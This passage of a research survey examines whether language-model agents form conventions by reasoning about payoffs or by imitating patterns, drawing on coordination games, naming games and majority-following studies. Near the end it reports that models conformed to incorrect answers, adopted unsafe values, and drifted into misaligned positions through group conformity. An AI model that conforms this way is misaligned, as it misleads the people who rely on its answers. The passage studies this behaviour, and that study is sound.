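Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its accuracy at judging whether another agent's move broke a norm rose from 53% to 80%. But when it had to learn a new norm by taking part in the community, it scored zero after training on these judgements alone. It scored 13.7% after training on both judgements and its own actions, even though each new norm belonged to a family it had trained on. After training, it still barely revised its beliefs when it saw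 what happened to others.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, propose a way to learn norms that is neither copying nor solving a game for its equilibria. The learner assumes that most people follow some shared set of rules while pursuing their own ends. It starts with a list of possible rules and, after each action it sees, updates the probability of each one. Write ν for a candidate rule and *P*ₜ(ν) for its probability after *t* observations. When somebody takes action *a* in state *s*, the update is

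$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\;\propto\;P_t(\nu)\,\pi(a\mid s,\nu), \qquad \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\;\propto\; e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}.$$

Here *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action to someone who obeys the rule, and π is the resulting probability that they take it. The learner makes the same calculation for someone who isn't subject to the rule and compares the two.

Suppose a villager passes an apple on someone else's land. Taking it is worth 1 to him and walking on is worth 0, so without a rule he would take it 73% of the time. If a rule forbids this and breaking it feels like a loss of 3, he would take the apple only 12% of the time. A learner that starts by giving the rule a 5% chance will raise that to 15% after seeing one person walk past, and to 95% after seeing five. If the sixth person takes the apple, the probability drops to 76%.

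Now suppose the apple is so far out of the way that taking it would be worth −2 even without a rule. Most people would walk past it anyway, so the learner would need to see about 49 of them do so to become equally confident. Even when payoffs can't determine the content of a norm, the learner can use them to find where people are giving something up, which is where a rule is most likely to be affecting their behaviour. A clone would treat both sets of passers-by as the same evidence about walking past apples.

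Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world with orchards, a river that needed cleaning and three experienced agents who followed up to five norms. The learner considered 68 candidate norms and acquired most of the ones in use within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions. It had trouble with a rule that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. The farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist.

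The learner also accepted far too many rules. With five norms in force, it found 83% of them, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or about nine false rules for every four true ones. Some false rules covered situations that never arose. For example, because the other agents kept the river clean, the learner inferred a ban on moving when it was very dirty. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The method updates each candidate separately, so finding one rule that explained the behaviour didn't make the alternatives less likely to be accepted. Like the language models, this learner overestimated how much of what it saw was normative, but here the researchers could trace the errors to particular shortcuts in the inference.

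The experiments involved no punishment. Agents obeyed because the designers had made them dislike breaking any rule they believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a "normative equilibrium" as a state in which agents share the same beliefs about the rules, mostly comply with them, and have no incentive to stop. If agents dislike violations enough, nearly any rule can be part of such an equilibrium. When three learners started without any norms, they watched one another, tried out tentative rules and converged on a shared set, though many of the rules served no purpose. The method therefore has the same problem that enforcement creates for premise 2, but deals with it by weighing evidence among a definite list of candidate rules.

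Rules that mention rivers and apples rather than particular squares should carry over to a new map, but carrying them over to a new game is harder. If the river stopped affecting the orchard, the learner would keep cleaning it, while a person might ask what the rule was for. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this and suggest that agents should rely on learned rules in familiar situations and reconsider them in new ones. To do that, an agent would need to understand the payoffs well enough to tell which of its rules solve a problem and which are arbitrary.

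The learner is also limited by its list of candidate norms, as were the agents that recognise a partner from a list of types. The researchers generated the 68 rules by combining a few conditions and thresholds, and the learner could not have learned a community's norm that wasn't among them. They suggest using a language model to supply the starting probabilities, since it was trained on a great deal of text about the kinds of rules that people have.

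## What language models do when they need a convention

A language model first learns to predict human text, which makes it an imitator by the definitions used so far. But its prompt can state the rules and payoffs of a game, and its training text contains a lot of human reasoning about games. A model that needs a convention might therefore work out a solution that suits the payoffs and its partner, or it might complete a familiar pattern. Both approaches often lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices when the payoffs, the partner or the wording changes.

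### One lamp and two natural codes

The most direct tests are in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, where Adrian Hayler and colleagues had models play nine small games. Some models played as text agents, which read a description of the game and choose one action at a time. Others played as code agents, which write a program in advance to play every role. The researchers prompted both kinds to aim for high scores with independently developed partners.

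In one game, Cat and Dog, strangers do best if Alice gives up 5 points to remove the barrier instead of signalling with the lamp. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that using "on" for the cat was inherently no better than using it for the dog, but chose the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 interpreted a lit lamp as a kind of warning, called "on" for the dog the natural convention, and guessed wrong.

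Suppose Bob will guess, and Alice thinks he shares her code with probability *q*. Signalling is then worth 20*q* − 10 to her, and removing the barrier is worth 5, so she should signal only if *q* is above 0.75. That much confidence in a stranger is hard to justify when two codes both seem natural.

Hayler and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not use the lamp to identify the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played in a way that suits strangers, removing the barrier as Alice and giving up as Bob when the lamp was their only clue.

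### New words and a new partner

The researchers then changed the game's description without changing the payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light. GPT models removed the barrier more often in that version, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B instead ended the game more often for a payoff of 1, and did so even more when the whole description was in German.

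Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable. "On" and "off" give players a weak cue about which signal goes with which animal, and red and blue may not, so a careful player could rely less on the lamp when the signals are colours. Sensitivity to the German version is harder to justify, because a model that had worked out in English that the code was arbitrary should reach the same conclusion in German.

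In a third version, the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy of the model. That is a good reason to signal if the model always favours the same code, and Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself that way. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned the lamp on for both animals, relying on a shared code that it didn't have.

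### Programs that meet other programs

The difference between self-play and cross-play is clearer with code agents. The table gives average scores for programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Game | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (ten rounds) | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
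| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each used much the same code from run to run, so their programs did well when paired with another program by the same model, scoring 9.54 for GPT-5.2 and 10.00 for Gemini 3 Pro. With other models' programs, they averaged −3.03 and −1.63 respectively. Many programs listed cat before dog and on before off, then matched the lists in order, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order is a fragile rule because it depends on the language, and in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

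These are familiar ways of ordering things, and different models seem to use different ones most often. A shared habit is enough to coordinate one model's programs, but agents that don't know each other need some reason to expect the same habit in each other.

### When the words give both sides the same cue

Shared meanings sometimes help a lot. In both versions of Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player can read that action as a signal. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, players can earn 10 with either of two opposite codes, or 8 with a safe option. Agents trained with learning rules such as other-play choose the safe option. The models' programs nearly all used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and earned 9.53 when paired with strangers.

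The original Tiny Hanabi has the same cards and actions but different payoffs, so that only the reverse of the alphabetical code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, earns 10 every time. Programs by Grok 4.1 Fast and by Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 with other programs by the same model in both versions, so these models must have reversed the code to suit the payoffs. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 10.00 in the other version to 2.64 in the original.

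This is probably the best evidence in the study that a model can treat a code as a solution to a particular game. But there were only three pairs of programs per model, and a model can calculate the single best code in a small table without thinking about its partner.

Hayler and colleagues also tested models on games where the payoffs and the wording favoured different choices. In one game, players could match on a lever worth 1.01 or on a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Neither choice is a mistake in itself. If the marked lever pays 1, a player should choose it whenever they think their partner is at least slightly more likely than not to choose it too. The models failed to coordinate because they chose different levers.

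In a game called Hint–Guess, a hinter shows a card from her own hand to indicate a card in the guesser's hand. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, but the guesser can still understand it because the hinter would have shown a closer match for any other card. Text agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) gave the same hint as people in every game in three of the four scenarios, and in 94% of games in the hardest one. Code agents instead relied on sorting the cards or counting positions.

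The text agents' success resembles people's use of a single token to mark a scorpion. But human writing contains many examples of this sort of inference, so we can't tell from the game whether the models worked it out afresh. A failure in a small version of Hanabi looks more like imitation of human text. A common mistake occurred when the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", an established convention that every hinted card will be played, but the player giving it did not.

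Models also found a solution that trial and error tends to miss. In one game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. If she jumps, Bob can infer that it's the trampoline and pull the lever. Two standard reinforcement learning methods usually settled on Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling, since neither gains by changing alone. Code agents from several models found the better equilibrium by reasoning about both players at once.

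### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning has mixed effects. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to wrongly treat a convention as already established. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 as effort increased are too noisy to establish a trend.

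The newest models in the study went the other way. The table shows how often each removed the barrier as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More effort helped Claude Opus 5 most. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at recognising that no convention exists.

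### Written principles for strangers

Designers who can't agree on a code might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues add such advice to the prompt and call it a coordination-friendly definition. In their hand-written version, they tell the agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. They suggest checking whether an equivalent code could replace the one in use, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

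The advice worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast text agents went from an average of −0.75 to 5.00, and programs written by different models went from −0.51 to 4.46. The advice reduced the rate of serious coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. It did little for code agents except in Cat and Dog and the game with the red arrow.

The same advice can stop agents from forming conventions they could safely form. Ad-Hoc Conventions, a game related to Cat and Dog, lasts ten rounds, so a pair can establish a code by seeing what worked. Always revealing the answer earns 50. Pairs of Grok agents averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents 82.7 without the advice, but both averaged exactly 50 with it. The advice still lowered the failure rate, because revealing is safe, so it looks much better when judged by failures than by scores.

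Another ten-round game, based on Crawford and Haller's problem from economics, suggests that models can treat a lucky match as a precedent. Two players choose among five levers with no shared numbering. If they pick at random until they match and then repeat the successful levers, they match about 6.4 times on average. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1 matches and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2, each playing with a copy of itself.

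Agents therefore need to recognize when they can rely on an arbitrary convention. A code that is likely to fail in the first round may be the best option by the fifth. The researchers point out that off-belief learning has the same weakness, since it ignores any code that forms during play. They prefer excessive caution to codes that fail badly, which makes sense for a single meeting but is a serious drawback when partners meet repeatedly.

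They also had GPT-5.4 write and revise principles automatically, keeping those that helped programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in two training games. The resulting text was about two thirds shorter. Its advice is to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under any of several plausible ways the partner might interpret the situation. When Grok played as a text agent, this version helped it more than the hand-written one did, but neither improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

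### Examples against principles

An appendix compares the written principles with examples, which is close to comparing understanding the problem with copying behaviour. The researchers showed models a description and a successful playthrough of three other games, then paired the models to play Cat and Dog. They tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations of roles, with five games for each combination.

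The average score across the 16 combinations was 3.3 with no help, 4.3 with examples and 5.0 with the principles. Five combinations earned the safe 5 in every game without help, seven with examples and all 16 with the principles. With so few games, the examples may not have helped at all.

The comparison somewhat favours the principles. They nearly state the answer to Cat and Dog, because they rule out arbitrary signals and leave removing the barrier as the obvious choice. The examples conflicted, since players took a safe option in one and built a code over several rounds in another. A model therefore had to work out which game Cat and Dog resembled more, which is the usual problem in extending a precedent.

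### Repeated games and identical copies

Older experiments tested whether models adjust to a partner over many rounds. In Battle of the Sexes, both players earn more when their choices match, but each prefers a different option. People often solve this by taking turns. According to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 didn't take turns and did poorly with a partner who did. When the researchers varied the payoffs, GPT-4 still repeated whichever option gave it the higher payoff in that version. It responded to its own payoffs but didn't adapt its choices to its partner's.

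*FAIRGAME* (2025) comes closest to rerunning the experiment on later models. It had pairs of agents play the same kind of game repeatedly. Claude 3.5 ended close to perfect coordination and GPT-4o reached a moderate level. Mistral Large did worse, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. So not all language models failed to coordinate, even among models that are now old.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games in which each model was told that every other player was the same model. In two-player games, two of the models consistently earned more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium used as a benchmark. Most models with downloadable weights gained less, and performance fell considerably in teams of four or more. A high score with a copy is ambiguous evidence, because two copies may match just because they have the same habits.

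*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, larger models cooperated every time with copies of themselves but defected when paired with a small model that defected. The paper describes this as a best response, but a model that just copied its partner's last move would do the same. A game in which the best reply to an aggressive partner is to yield, like the one with the pedestrian and the vehicle, would distinguish these explanations.

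### A naming game with a reward for matching

Larger populations of models can settle on a shared convention, much as people did in the online naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, usually with 24 agents choosing from ten letters. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers prompted agents to maximise their own points given how the other player behaved, but didn't mention a wider population. Each agent could remember its last five rounds.

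In this experiment, agreement did have a payoff. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds per agent, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. This is a sensible response to the payoffs for an agent that knows only what its last partner chose, but an agent that always copied its last partner would do the same. Because the payoffs never changed, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

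The choice of letters affected the agents' behaviour in a way the payoffs don't explain. When a Llama 3.1 agent had failed to coordinate twice, first choosing M while its partner chose Q and then choosing Q while its partner chose M, it picked M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it would have picked Q equally often if the letters didn't matter, but it did so only 45.1% of the time. Ashery and colleagues found no significant preference for either letter before the first round. The preference appeared as agents built up different histories, and it led whole populations towards M.

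It could even override a working convention. After all the Llama 3.1 agents had settled on Q, the population drifted to M without anyone promoting it. An agent that is the only one to abandon a universal convention loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so these agents were not reliably choosing the best response to their own experience. In other populations, the researchers added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

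*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can amplify or reverse a model's initial preference, or create a new one, depending on the size of the group. It is therefore risky to predict a population's convention from a single model's choices.

### Agreement without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of AI agents that got no reward for agreeing (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026). One agent at a time updated its choice. The prompt, given in their 2024 preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed the agent a list of its "friends" and the option each supported, such as *k* or *z*, and asked it to name the option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, and the prompt mentioned no points, shared task or goal.

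Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big].$$

The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. An agent chooses at random if β is 0, joins the majority 60% of the time if β is 1, and joins it 82% of the time if β is 3.75. A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

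For most models, β fell as groups grew. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. The other models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and the three sizes of Claude 3.

The agents gained nothing by agreeing, and the prompt didn't give them a coordination problem to solve, so this is evidence of conformity rather than coordination. A tendency to follow majorities would still help a newcomer on the road, where matching other drivers matters, but it would mislead them in a game that rewards players for being different.

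The wording of the options could weaken models' tendency to follow the majority. When the options were "yes" and "no", models were so biased toward "yes" that they sometimes chose it even when everyone else in the group chose "no". Meaningless letters had much less effect, and the strongest models behaved the same with every pair of letters tested.

Follow-up work suggests that models still conform when they have a good reason not to. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two preprints in which models conformed to incorrect answers and adopted unsafe values. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that individually aligned agents can settle into misaligned positions through conformity alone. He also cautions that the original experiment shows a basic ingredient of coordination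 but doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Names that spread through open-ended worlds

Agents also develop shared words when nobody has set up a naming game. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), by Henry Price, Andrea Baronchelli and others, traces names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few spread. An agent was more likely to adopt a name it had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network.

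The pattern of exposure is consistent with copying. A shared name can also be useful because it saves agents from describing a tool or a plan again, but that benefit is indirect and much harder to measure than 100 points for a match. In follow-up experiments, agents labelled objects that had no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. This shows that the labels were arbitrary, as conventions should be, but not why an individual agent adopted one.

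Baronchelli (2026) discusses similar cases in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. In the simulation Emergence World, agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", although nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. In a separate incident, agents in OpenAI evaluations found a shared message board and developed rules for using it. They used words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to help manage shared resources, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after encountering impersonation.

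The signatures are some evidence that the agents understood what their old practice was for, because they changed it when it stopped working. But plenty of human text describes signing messages as a remedy for impersonation, so the agents may have imitated that instead.

### A test that would separate the two readings

A better test would have two parts. The first would change the payoffs and keep the wording as close as possible to the original. A model that treats a convention as a solution to a coordination problem should change its behaviour as the new payoffs require, while a model that completes a familiar pattern should carry on as before. The second part would keep the payoffs and change the names, the order of the options or the language, which should change the behaviour of only the pattern-completing model.

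People who understand a coordination game use words as cues when the payoffs leave a tie, so a model that does the same hasn't necessarily misunderstood the game. Changing the wording is a better test of understanding when the payoffs and the partner already determine the best choice, as they do for strangers in Cat and Dog.

Several studies contain part of this test.

| Study | Payoffs changed, labels kept | Labels or language changed, payoffs kept |
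|---|---|---|
| *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* | Two models' programs reversed their code in Tiny Hanabi | Text agents changed their play in Cat and Dog |
| *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* | GPT-4 switched to its own preferred option | Not part of this comparison |
| Ashery and colleagues | Payoffs stayed the same | Llama 3.1 treated mirror-image histories differently |
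| De Marzo and colleagues | No payoffs | "Yes" and "no" changed choices, and letters mostly didn't |

The first study comes closest, but it changed the payoffs for code agents in one game and the wording for text agents in another. Cat and Dog allows both changes. If removing the barrier costs *c*, and Bob will guess when he sees a signal, Alice should signal instead of removing the barrier only when she is more than 1 − *c*/20 confident that he shares her code. That threshold is 95% at a cost of 1 and 55% at a cost of 9. Researchers could vary *c*, repeat every condition with colours and in German, and see whether a model's choices depend on the cost or the wording.

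An even smaller change would work for the naming game, where the prompt could award 100 points for choosing *different* letters and deduct 50 for choosing the same one. An agent that used the payoffs would stop copying its last partner, while one that only conformed would keep matching and lose points.
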